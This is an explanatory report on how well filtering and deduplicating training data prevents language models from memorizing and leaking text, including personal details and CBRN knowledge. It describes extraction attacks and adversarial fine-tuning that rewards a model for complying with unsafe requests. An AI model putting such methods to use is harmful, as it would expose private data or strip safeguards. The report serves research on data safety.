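# How well filtering training data prevents later leakage and misbehavior in AI models

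## How training data is filtered and what can still go wrong

Data filtering is the practice of removing or masking chosen material in training data before a developer trains an AI model on it. It matters most for large language models, which get most of their knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers want the weights to store much of this material, such as grammar, arithmetic and the capital of Peru. But the same process can also store a stranger's phone number, a page of a copyrighted novel or a method for growing a dangerous virus, and it can leave the model with a tendency to answer in insults. Developers filter in the hope that the finished model cannot reveal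 or use material that was kept out of its training.

Two other techniques serve the same purpose. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit, during training, on how much any one record can change the finished model. Unlearning changes a model after training so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge.

### From raw web pages to a training corpus

Most training text comes from the web. Developers collect it with crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find, and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also add licensed material, source code, scanned documents and text generated by other models.

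The first filter excludes websites by address. OpenAI (2025) excludes known aggregators of personal data and websites with a record of spam, illegal content or harmful material. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company also consulted the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which domains to leave out for that model. A blocklist takes almost no work to apply, but it can't catch unwanted material on unlisted sites.

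Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for the next steps. Beam is the first model from Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The company started with 245 billion raw web pages, and deleting exact copies left 97 billion documents. Small classifiers then sorted these into mathematics, code, science and engineering, other English text, and text in other languages. Reflection processed the last group separately, and the rest came to 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut that to 52.7 trillion. Simple rules about features such as document length and average word length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers that score page quality cut it to 9.7 trillion, about 9% of the 111 trillion.

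Nearly all of this filtering serves the model's competence and has little to do with safety. A clear, well-organized page on culturing a pathogen would pass. Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated passages, serves both purposes, and Reflection lists it among its safety measures as a guard against memorization. Even after deduplication, a model may be trained on the same text more than once. Reflection deliberately repeated its better material, turning 13.7 trillion unique tokens into 23.8 trillion training tokens and using code 2.3 times on average. That is still far less repetition than for a licence notice or a news story that appears thousands of times on the web.

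Developers do not all apply filters in the same order. Reflection removed near-duplicates before it applied its quality rules, which left fewer documents to judge. OpenAI blocks known bad sites, then deduplicates, then scrubs personally identifiable information (PII). PII scrubbing finds details such as names, addresses and phone numbers and either deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. Older scrubbing tools look for fixed formats, which works for email addresses. But OpenAI, in presenting its own tool, Privacy Filter, notes that such rules often miss subtler personal information and handle context poorly. Context matters because the same street address may belong to a shop or to a private person.

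Developers usually also use topic classifiers, which are models that score each document for how likely it is to concern an unwanted subject. For GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, OpenAI used them to filter out sexual material involving children, hateful content, violence, and material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards.

### What a filter misses and what it wrongly removes

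Any of these filters can miss unwanted material or remove material that should have been kept. Recall is the share of unwanted material that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed material that was unwanted. When unwanted material is rare, a filter can have high recall but very low precision.

In a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 1,000 of them unwanted, a classifier with 95% recall that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would catch 950 unwanted documents and miss 50. It would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless documents. If the developer deleted everything flagged, only 950 of the 10,940 deleted documents would be unwanted, a precision of about 9%. The harmless documents deleted would tend to be those that most resemble the unwanted ones, such as ordinary virology papers, so the lost knowledge would be closely related to what the developer meant to remove.

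A developer can set the classifier to flag fewer documents, but then it misses more harmful ones. A more accurate classifier helps. Reflection's detector for scanned pages where its text-recognition model got stuck repeating itself wrongly flags only 0.06% of clean pages. At that rate, the example would lose 599 harmless documents instead of 9,990, and precision would rise to about 61%. Off-the-shelf quality rules can remove far more text worth keeping. When Reflection tested a widely used set on technical web text it had decided to keep, the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens.

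Missed documents also matter when the corpus is large. In a corpus of 97 billion documents, the proportions in the example would leave about 4.85 million unwanted ones behind. Recall is hard to measure because it requires finding the documents that the filter missed. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the example would contain about ten unwanted ones, too few to distinguish a recall of 95% from one of 80%. Reflection had this problem with garbled pages, so it drew extra samples from the kinds of page most at risk and then weighted the results to reflect the true proportions. This method should work equally well for phone numbers or text about nerve agents.

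### Four harms and three kinds of access

Developers aim filters at four different harms, and success means something different for each.

Verbatim leakage occurs when a model outputs training text word for word, such as a page of a novel or a password left in a code file. A filter to prevent it has a definite target, the copies of that text in the training data.

A model can disclose personal facts without copying its training text. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives the example of a training sentence that states John Smith's phone number. If the model later produces a very different sentence about calling John Smith at that number, it has disclosed the number, but a test for copied text would miss it.

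A model may piece together dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, from hundreds of papers and textbooks, even if no single passage contains it. Many of these sources also teach things a doctor would want the model to learn. Researchers call the subject the model should not learn the "forget domain" and everything it should still learn the "retain domain". The border between them is often a matter of judgment.

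A bad propensity is a tendency to behave badly, such as by insulting or deceiving users. It differs from knowledge, since a model may know slurs without using them. Deleting training data seems least suited to preventing this kind of harm. In the GPT-4o system card (the safety document released with the model), OpenAI wrote that most of its effective mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot address "nuanced and context-specific harms".

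The protection a filter gives also depends on what the user can do with the model. In ordinary prompting, the user types a question and the model answers only from its weights, so a gap in its knowledge gives considerable protection.

Many models can also search the web, and users can paste documents into the prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models that come with a browsing tool, which lets them fetch information they did not learn in training. A model with such a tool can find a virology paper on the web even if the paper was filtered out of its pretraining data, so it only needs to be able to understand the paper, not remember it.

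Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, or train it further, on any text they like. Adversarial fine-tuning is fine-tuning by an outsider who wants to give the model knowledge or behavior that its developer removed. Tamper resistance is the amount of such training needed to undo a safeguard. The stakes are higher than with a model available only through a company's website because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the developer can't add more safeguards or revoke access once the weights are released.

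### Memorization and extraction

Researchers have precise definitions for verbatim leakage. A model has memorized a training passage if its weights encode the passage so that the model can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. Extraction is getting the model to output the passage.

To test for memorization, researchers usually split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, commonly 50 tokens each, and give the model the prefix. If the model continues with the exact suffix, the passage counts as memorized. Satvaty and colleagues call this discoverable memorization, which can only be tested with access to the training text. Memorization is extractable if an adversary without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce the suffix. This is harder, so researchers tend to treat the amount of discoverable memorization as a ceiling on what an outsider could recover.

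In its simplest form the test has the model pick the most probable token at every step, so that each prefix has one continuation and each passage gets a yes or a no. Chat systems, however, generally sample: they choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and the same prefix leads to different continuations on different tries. The probabilistic version of the definition counts how likely the right one is. The probability q of the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

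q = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | p, s₁, …, s₄₉)

If a model has probability q of producing the suffix in one try, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1%, the chance over a hundred tries is about 63%.

The two versions, always taking the most likely token and sampling, can give different results. Suppose a model is almost certain of 49 tokens in a 50-token suffix but gives the remaining one a probability of 40%, against 60% for an alternative. The model never completes the passage if it always takes the most likely token, but completes it about 40% of the time if it samples. Counting only exact matches also misses some memorization. Satvaty and colleagues cite work by Ippolito and colleagues in which including close matches raised measured memorization by up to a factor of two.

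### Why researchers train the same model twice

When an attacker fails to extract text from a filtered model, the filter may have worked, but the attacker's prompts may also have been poor, the text may have been too rare for the model to memorize anyway, or later safety training may have taught the model to decline. A failed attack on a finished model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and even a successful attack gives only a lower bound on how much the model has memorized. In an early attack on OpenAI's GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues confirmed about 0.00001% of the training data as memorized. Satvaty and colleagues attribute this tiny figure to the labor of verification, since the attackers checked outputs by hand with Google searches.

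A filtering ablation avoids most of these problems. The developer trains the same model twice, with the same architecture, procedure and amount of text, once with the filter and once without it. If the two models differ by more than chance variation between training runs, the filter is the cause. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, used this design to compare a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens without any filtering with versions trained using filters of different strengths. The unfiltered model shows what there was to prevent and provides a baseline for measuring how much performance filtering loses on everything else.

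OpenAI filtered CBRN material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss-120b, then further trained the model as an attacker might. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, trained it to browse the web and gave it expert data relevant to biological risk. The resulting model still fell short of the level that OpenAI classes as High capability in biology and chemistry. This is useful evidence about the model but hardly any evidence about the filter, because OpenAI does not report giving an unfiltered version the same training. As far as outsiders can tell, an unfiltered version might have scored the same.

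The obstacle is mostly cost. Pretraining Beam used 6,144 high-end chips for almost four weeks, and few developers would repeat that to test a filter. Stella Biderman of the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) that the expense keeps most academic and nonprofit groups out of this research.

Ablations take less compute on small models. Reflection tests every proposed change to its pretraining data on a series of models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those used for any one token), and it treats differences in training efficiency below 5% as noise. But larger models memorize more, so a small ablation may understate how much the full-size model would leak.

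### What developers disclose

Reflection used those small models to show that its quality classifier beats a public alternative. It gives much less detail about its safety filtering. The company says it removed duplicates and near-duplicates, filtered out sexual and similar "not safe for work" content, and scrubbed sensitive personal information across all its pretraining data. It reports no precision, recall or before-and-after comparison for any of these steps, although it reports 98.2% precision and 96.5% recall for its detector of blank pages in scanned documents. Reflection also says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that it did not run a filter built specifically for biological weapons on Beam's training data.

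OpenAI discloses about as little on gpt-oss. It states in the model card that it reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Neither passage gives the share of documents the filters removed or estimates how many they missed.

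European law has led AI developers to publish more documents about their training data, but not much more detail. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the template's section on data processing covers only how providers respect copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining and how they remove illegal content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has one sentence on removing illegal content, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra lists measures that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, so readers cannot tell which ones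 the company used.

By early August, researchers had found 39 of these summaries and graded 38, mostly at C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). In Goldman's article, Biderman says companies disclose little because they fear competitors and copyright claims.

Outside pressure has not targeted this gap either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators, includes questions on why a developer processes its data and what techniques it uses. But its question about whether mitigations work covers only those that developers apply after pretraining.

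## Removing duplicate text

Deduplication is now standard practice in building training corpora, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Much of the evidence that it reduces memorization goes back to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021). They examined four English datasets, including C4, a cleaned selection of about 360 million documents from Common Crawl, and RealNews, a collection of 31 million news articles. The builders of both had already removed some duplicates, yet one 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4.

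Simple checks miss this kind of repetition because the same passage often appears in pages that otherwise differ, and because many pages are only nearly identical. Lee and colleagues wrote a tool for each problem.

### Finding exact repeats with a suffix array

Comparing every passage in a corpus with every other would take far too long, so the first tool sorts the text instead. It joins all the documents into one long string and lists every suffix, meaning the text from a given position through to the end. It then puts the suffixes in alphabetical order. The sorted list is called a suffix array. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with the word "banana", whose six suffixes sort into this order (the number is the letter at which each one starts):

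a (6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5), nana (3)

Sorting puts repeated text side by side. The neighbors "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so that string must occur twice in the word, at letters 4 and 2. The tool can therefore find repeats by reading the list once and comparing each entry with the next.

In a real corpus, the method looks for passages of at least 50 tokens that documents share. It cuts the shared passage out of one document and leaves the rest of that document in place. The team inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no accidental ones, and doubled the threshold to be cautious.

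### Finding near copies with MinHash

The second tool looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. Much of what it found in C4 was computer-generated text, identical except for dates and the names of places, businesses and products.

It treats each document as a set of five-word runs. The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard index, s, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. For example, if two 100-word pages differ in one word near the middle, each page has 96 runs, five of which contain the changed word. The pages share 91 of 101 distinct runs, so s is 0.90.

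Calculating s for every pair of documents would again take too long, so the tool estimates it with a method called MinHash. A hash function gives each run a number that looks random but is always the same for that run. The tool keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every run in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two documents' smallest numbers match only if both documents contain that run. The chance of a match is therefore s.

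The tool does this with 9,000 hash functions and arranges the results in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

Under this formula, the chance that two pages become a candidate pair drops steeply as s falls. The two pages that differ in one word are nearly certain to become one. With three scattered changes, s falls to 0.73 and the chance to about 56%. With five, s is 0.59 and the chance is only about 1%, although 95 of the 100 words still match. The tool then checks each candidate pair by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other, and deletes surplus documents in full. The largest cluster of near copies in C4 had 250,933 documents.

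The near-copy tool marked 3% of the documents in C4 and almost 14% of those in RealNews as duplicates. The exact-match tool found that repeated passages contained 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% of those in RealNews.

### About ten times less copying

To test the effect of filtering, Lee and colleagues then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near copies and one on C4 without exact repeats. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The team counted a generated token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token run that also appeared word for word in the training data.

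After one pass through the data, 1.93% of the original model's output was memorized by this measure, compared with 0.19% after removing near-copies and 0.14% after removing exact copies. After a second pass, the figures were 1.57%, 0.26% and 0.17%. Removing duplicates therefore reduced memorized output by a factor of 10–14 after one pass, but only 6–9 after two.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated a million samples from each of two language models. The model trained on the original C4 dataset reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data. The model trained on C4 with exact repeats removed reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

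These effects are large, but they cover copied text of every kind. Lee and colleagues did not count phone numbers separately from slogans, and much of the memorized text they looked at was fairly innocuous. The models also copied more when prompted. Given the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the original model continued with a near copy of the real text over 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but still more often for documents that had duplicates in the original data than for documents that never had any.

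### How memorization grows with the number of copies

Removing duplicates has such a large effect because the rate at which a model generates a passage rises much faster than the number of copies in its training data. Kandpal and colleagues found that a passage with ten copies turns up about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Deleting nine of the ten copies would therefore cut the rate by about 99.9%, rather than the 90% expected if the rate were proportional to the number of copies. The researchers saw the same steep rise in models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and with several ways of sampling.

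Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured discoverable memorization, which is closer to the worst case because the prompt is the real beginning of a training passage. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus of web text, books and code. The share of passages whose next 50 tokens a model produced exactly followed a log-linear law:

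share extractable ≈ a + b × log(number of copies)

Each tenfold increase in copies thus adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Kandpal and colleagues found a much steeper curve, but they measured how often models produce a passage unprompted. The two results are compatible because a model may need many copies to produce a passage unprompted, but far fewer to complete it when prompted with its beginning. Memorization grows in the same way with model size and prompt length. A model with ten times the parameters memorized 19 percentage points more of the test passages, and the largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of them from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

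Carlini and colleagues also ran their test on the three models from the C4 experiment and found that deduplication helped only for passages with up to about 100 copies. For passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original C4, removing exact duplicates cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. Passages with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those in any group with fewer copies.

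Their explanation is that matching is never perfect. If a tool misses 5% of the copies of every passage, a passage with 20 copies still has one left, which hardly matters, but a passage with 1,000 copies has 50, enough for a model to learn it well. Heavily repeated text also tends to exist in many versions, since sites adapt it by changing a name or a date. If those changes fall every 40 tokens, the versions share no run of 50 tokens, so a tool that looks for such runs misses them. Under the MinHash formula, a few changes can also be enough for a pair of short pages to escape detection.

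Near copies of this kind each add about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, according to an estimate by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye cited in *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from the text that users give to models. Imperfect matching is still a hypothesis, however, because Carlini and colleagues do not report how many copies of the most repeated passages remained in the deduplicated data.

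### A much weaker result on the Pile

EleutherAI trained two versions of its Pythia family of models, one on the Pile and one on a deduplicated copy of it. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test with prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original Pile completed 1.62% of the sequences. The models trained on the deduplicated copy memorized slightly less.

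In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues compared the two versions by prompting each with short random snippets of Wikipedia instead of the training data. They had each model generate a billion tokens and looked for 50-token sequences that matched the training data. From the results, they extrapolated a lower bound on how many such sequences an attacker could eventually extract.

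| Pythia model | Share of output memorized | Different sequences found | Extrapolated lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, original Pile | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, original Pile | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

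The extrapolated total fell by 5% for the smaller model and by almost nothing for the larger one. But the share of output that was memorized rose for both, and Nasr and colleagues do not explain why.

They attribute the small drop in the total to coarse deduplication. A filter that compares whole documents will keep two different program files that open with the same licence. Licences and code snippets were among the passages from the Pile that every size of GPT-Neo had memorized. But Lee and colleagues' tool for finding near-copies also compared whole documents, and on C4 it cut copying by a factor of six to ten. Coarse matching can explain the difference only if the Pile has much more text than C4 that repeats inside otherwise different documents.

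Biderman and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that training made about one and a half passes through the deduplicated Pile, so the models saw about half of the text twice. Reflection did something similar when it deduplicated Beam's data and then repeated the better parts. Extra passes do increase memorization. In one of Kandpal and colleagues' models, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the rate at which training text reappeared. But the C4 results suggest that extra passes are not a sufficient explanation either, because the deduplicated models there still copied seven to eleven times less after two passes than the original model did after one.

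Training a model for a single pass over the Pile with exact repeats removed would help separate the two explanations. The closest available comparison is with OPT, another family of open models, which was trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile. Carlini and colleagues found that an OPT model with 66 billion parameters had memorized a smaller share of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. However, OPT's corpus also left out parts of the Pile and added other sources, so they could not tell whether careful curation or the different data explained the result.

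### Controlled copies in Hubble

All these studies relied on duplicates already in the corpus, and text that appears hundreds of times is unusual in other ways too. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, an older type of model trained on C4, memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because the less repeated group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

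Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided the problem by randomly assigning the number of copies of each text. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into an already deduplicated web corpus, each 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, along with matching models without the insertions.

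More copies again meant more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer of them. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized a passage less than models trained on 100 billion, so the risk depends on the copies' share of the corpus. Timing also affected memorization. When the passages were inserted only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them; when they were inserted only in the last quarter, it memorized more than if they had been spread throughout. Earlier work on Pythia, which Biderman and colleagues cite, had found no effect of position. Wei and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they varied position deliberately, although they tested it only in models with 1 billion parameters.

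Hubble also shows that the number of copies at which memorization becomes detectable depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages it had seen when they had four copies in the training data. A test for exact reproduction detected no memorization until there were 16 copies.

Removing repeated wording may not do much to prevent leakage of personal facts. Wei and colleagues trained some models on differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the facts. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded versions supplied them from the person's name alone more often than the one trained on exact copies. Suffix arrays and MinHash both compare wording, so neither would reliably link such versions. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*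 (2026) reports that the more capable a model is, the more texts with the same meaning act as repeats of each other during training. That paper is about wasted training, not leakage, but it suggests that as models improve, tools based on wording will miss more of what functions as a duplicate.

### What deduplication costs

Removing duplicates from a dataset the size of C4 takes little computation. Lee and colleagues built the suffix array in under 12 hours on one 96-core machine, then removed the repeats in less than an hour. Removing near-copies used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours, under 1% of their estimate for training one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, and it shortened training by about five hours because there was less text to train on. At trillions of tokens, computation becomes the main obstacle, and *Beyond the Black Box* describes deduplication at that scale as an engineering compromise.

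The deduplicated models predicted unseen text as well as the original model, and in some cases their perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was up to 10% lower. They did worse only on test documents that had duplicates in the training data, because the original model had already seen that text.

Removing duplicates also has less visible drawbacks, which Lee and colleagues name but did not measure. Some repetition is useful, since a model that answers factual questions without looking anything up depends on memorized facts. Removing exact duplicates can also delete a line of attribution that many documents repeat but keep the content it credits, so the model learns the text without its source.

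### Why a secret that appears once is not protected

Deduplication leaves one copy of everything, so it does not remove a password or medical record that appears only once in the corpus. Lee and colleagues say deduplication is not enough for such data. Any protection comes from the fact that models tend not to memorize text they see only once.

Kandpal and colleagues found that small models very rarely reproduce passages that appear only once in the training data. Carlini and colleagues agree, but they expect much larger models to memorize many sequences that are repeated only a few times. In Hubble, inserting a test question into the training data just once raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks in models trained on 100 billion tokens.

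Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, looked for memorization of rare text directly. They define the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly given the real text before each one. If models that trained on a document get 80% of its tokens right and the others get 30%, the document's score is the difference, 0.5. To estimate the scores for each dataset, the team trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 did not.

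Text with many near copies scores low, because a model that wasn't trained on one version was probably trained on another. In RealNews, a formulaic article about stock options scored 0.04, while a recipe for pork and vegetable soup scored 0.58. Reports of specific events tended to score in the middle or above.

Only about 38,000 of the 2.01 million RealNews documents had a near copy, and among those the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39), so removing near copies would leave almost all the high-scoring documents in place. The scores probably overstate the danger, since these models were trained on the same data 60 times and predicting one token at a time is easier than reproducing a whole document. But they show that a single document can leave a clear trace in a model even when nothing else in the corpus resembles it.

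An attacker may also be able to recognize the few passages that still leak after deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues tested three methods for telling copied passages from new ones in a model's output. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random copied passage above a random new one, so guessing scores 0.5. Deduplication lowered the scores of two methods, from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The third method, which compares the model's predictions with those of a second model, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. Differential privacy is meant to limit the influence of single records like these, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that it still needs deduplication, because the influence of many copies adds up.

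## Deleted text that models still complete

To keep a particular text out of a model, a developer has to delete every copy, not just the duplicates. That requires a rule for what counts as a copy. Most rules compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A text counts as part of the training data if it shares a long enough run with a training document.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that deleting text by such a rule often does not stop a model from producing it.

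### Deleting memorized passages and retraining

The team trained four models of different sizes on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted when its most probable continuation matched the next 25 tokens exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages this way.

They then deleted those passages from the corpus. Their filter slid a 50-token window across the text and removed any window that shared a run of n tokens with a listed passage. With n = 50 the filter removed only exact copies, while with n = 5 a common phrase was enough to trigger it. The team then trained models from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test. The table shows the share of listed passages that each retrained model still completed.

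| Model size | Passages on the list | n = 50 | n = 20 | n = 10 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| *Approximate share of corpus deleted* | | 0.05% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 31% |

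The 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed about 60,700 of its memorized passages after exact copies were removed, and about 1,650 after the strictest filter. Under that filter, larger models still complete a slightly smaller share of their memorized passages but a larger number, because they memorize more to begin with.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-match version with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. They deleted 1,000 passages that the original model had memorized, and a new model trained after the deletion still completed 74.4% of them. The original model, which had trained with the passages in place, completed fewer of them at other points in its training than at the point used to select them. Some of the drop after deletion would therefore probably have occurred anyway, which makes exact matching look even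 less effective.

These percentages do not apply to deleted text in general. Both lists contain only passages that a model had already memorized, taken from the openings of documents, where websites tend to put headings and standard wording. Bordt and Pawelczyk found many software licences in their list. A paragraph that appeared only once in the corpus would probably not be on either list.

### Near copies, templates and patterns

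Liu and colleagues picked six surviving passages at random and searched the original corpus for text that differed from them by fewer than 20 tokens. All six had near copies that the filter had missed. One was the start of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a jury trial. Other pages quoted it with "state" in lower case, or with an ellipsis in place of a few words, and the model could still learn the full text from those.

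Text that survives deletion in this way is a real leak. The model can produce it because the filter failed to match some copies, and the model trained on them. This is harmless when the text is the Constitution, but the same thing could happen with a stolen medical letter that several websites had posted in slightly different forms.

Many of the other deleted texts that models still complete come from websites that fill in a template. One genealogy site, for example, uses the same sentences for every surname. When a prompt includes the surname, the model continues with the standard wording and copies the name into the right place. The model has memorized the template, but the prompt supplied the only specific detail, so little has leaked.

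Under the stricter filters, more of the deleted sequences that the model still completes are ones it could continue without having seen any copy, such as the alphabet or the ten times table, so they are not leaks. A list of US presidents with their terms of office is a harder case, because the model still completed it under even the five-token filter. That filter should have removed other lists with the same layout, so the model probably learned the dates from text that presented them differently. A model may be able to learn a private person's details in the same way if they appear on enough pages, and comparing the wording would not reveal the source.

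To estimate how many survivors were just patterns, Liu and colleagues checked whether two models trained on other data also completed them, and asked a third model to judge. By all three measures, patterns made up a larger share of the survivors as the filter became stricter. The researchers warn that none of these measures cleanly separates memorization from generalization. For instance, one of the comparison models had trained on another part of the same web collection, which could have contained the same templates. Still, they found no survivor that looked like anything other than a reconstruction from similar text or the continuation of a recognizable pattern.

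### Mosaic memory

Natural near copies vary in too many ways to show how much each one contributes, so Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) created their own in *Mosaic Memory*. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens each and hid each sequence in a different public-domain book, along with nine copies that each had a few tokens replaced. They then trained an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters further on the 100 books.

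To see what the model remembered, they used a membership test, which is meant to distinguish sequences in the training data from similar ones outside it. The test compares the model's predictions with those of a second model, as does the most robust of Kandpal and colleagues' three methods. It is scored on the same scale as their methods, where guessing gets 0.5.

The test scored 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with a single copy. It scored 0.87 when each altered version had four tokens replaced, and still scored 0.68 when each had 32 replaced. The model was evidently combining what the versions had in common, which Shilov and colleagues call mosaic memory.

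Whether altered versions of a sequence escape a filter depends on where the changes fall. With four changes at random positions, the longest run shared by any two versions averaged 61 tokens, so a filter for 50-token matches would usually have found some of the versions. When the team spaced the four changes evenly, the longest shared run averaged 41 tokens, short enough to escape that filter, and the test still scored 0.86.

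A single change can be enough in a shorter passage. Suppose that a local newspaper prints this invented sentence:

> Marta Lind, 62, of 14 Elm Street in Ashby, told the council Monday that engineers had found a cracked main under the road, promised to mend it by spring and then left the trench open all summer. Her kitchen tap had run brown since the winter storms, and her neighbors had complained to the water company three times.

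Another newspaper prints the same sentence in a different article, but with "yesterday" instead of "Monday". Counting each word as one token, the sentence has 60 tokens, and the change at the 34th leaves shared runs of 33 and 26. A filter that requires a 50-token match with the first sentence would therefore miss the second, leaving Marta Lind's age and address in the data. A filter that requires a 20-token match would catch it, but not if one more word were changed near the middle of each run.

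A later study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), measured how much an altered copy counts compared with an exact one. If ten altered copies raise the membership score as much as six exact copies would, each counts as 0.6. Across four models from different developers, copies with 10% of their tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65, and copies with half their tokens replaced still counted as 0.13 to 0.19. The figure of 0.8 that *Merlin* quotes is therefore near the top of the range. A high membership score does not mean that a model will output the text, but the researchers also tested extraction and found that altered copies contributed to a similar degree.

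Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases written by other language models counted as only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original phrasing counted for more. A copy with 15 tokens in 100 replaced at random, which garbles the meaning, counted as 0.43. Filters that compare wording therefore at least measure a relevant property for preventing verbatim leakage. But models can still learn facts from reworded text, as Hubble's models did from reworded biographies. Shilov and colleagues caution that they used small models and added their sequences after the main pretraining, so larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

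Altered copies are common in real corpora. The team sampled 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset from which its makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that each sequence also had about 4,000 near copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing everything with a 50-token match would still leave about 2,500 copies per sequence within 20 edits. This supports Carlini and colleagues' explanation for why deduplication did so little for the most repeated passages.

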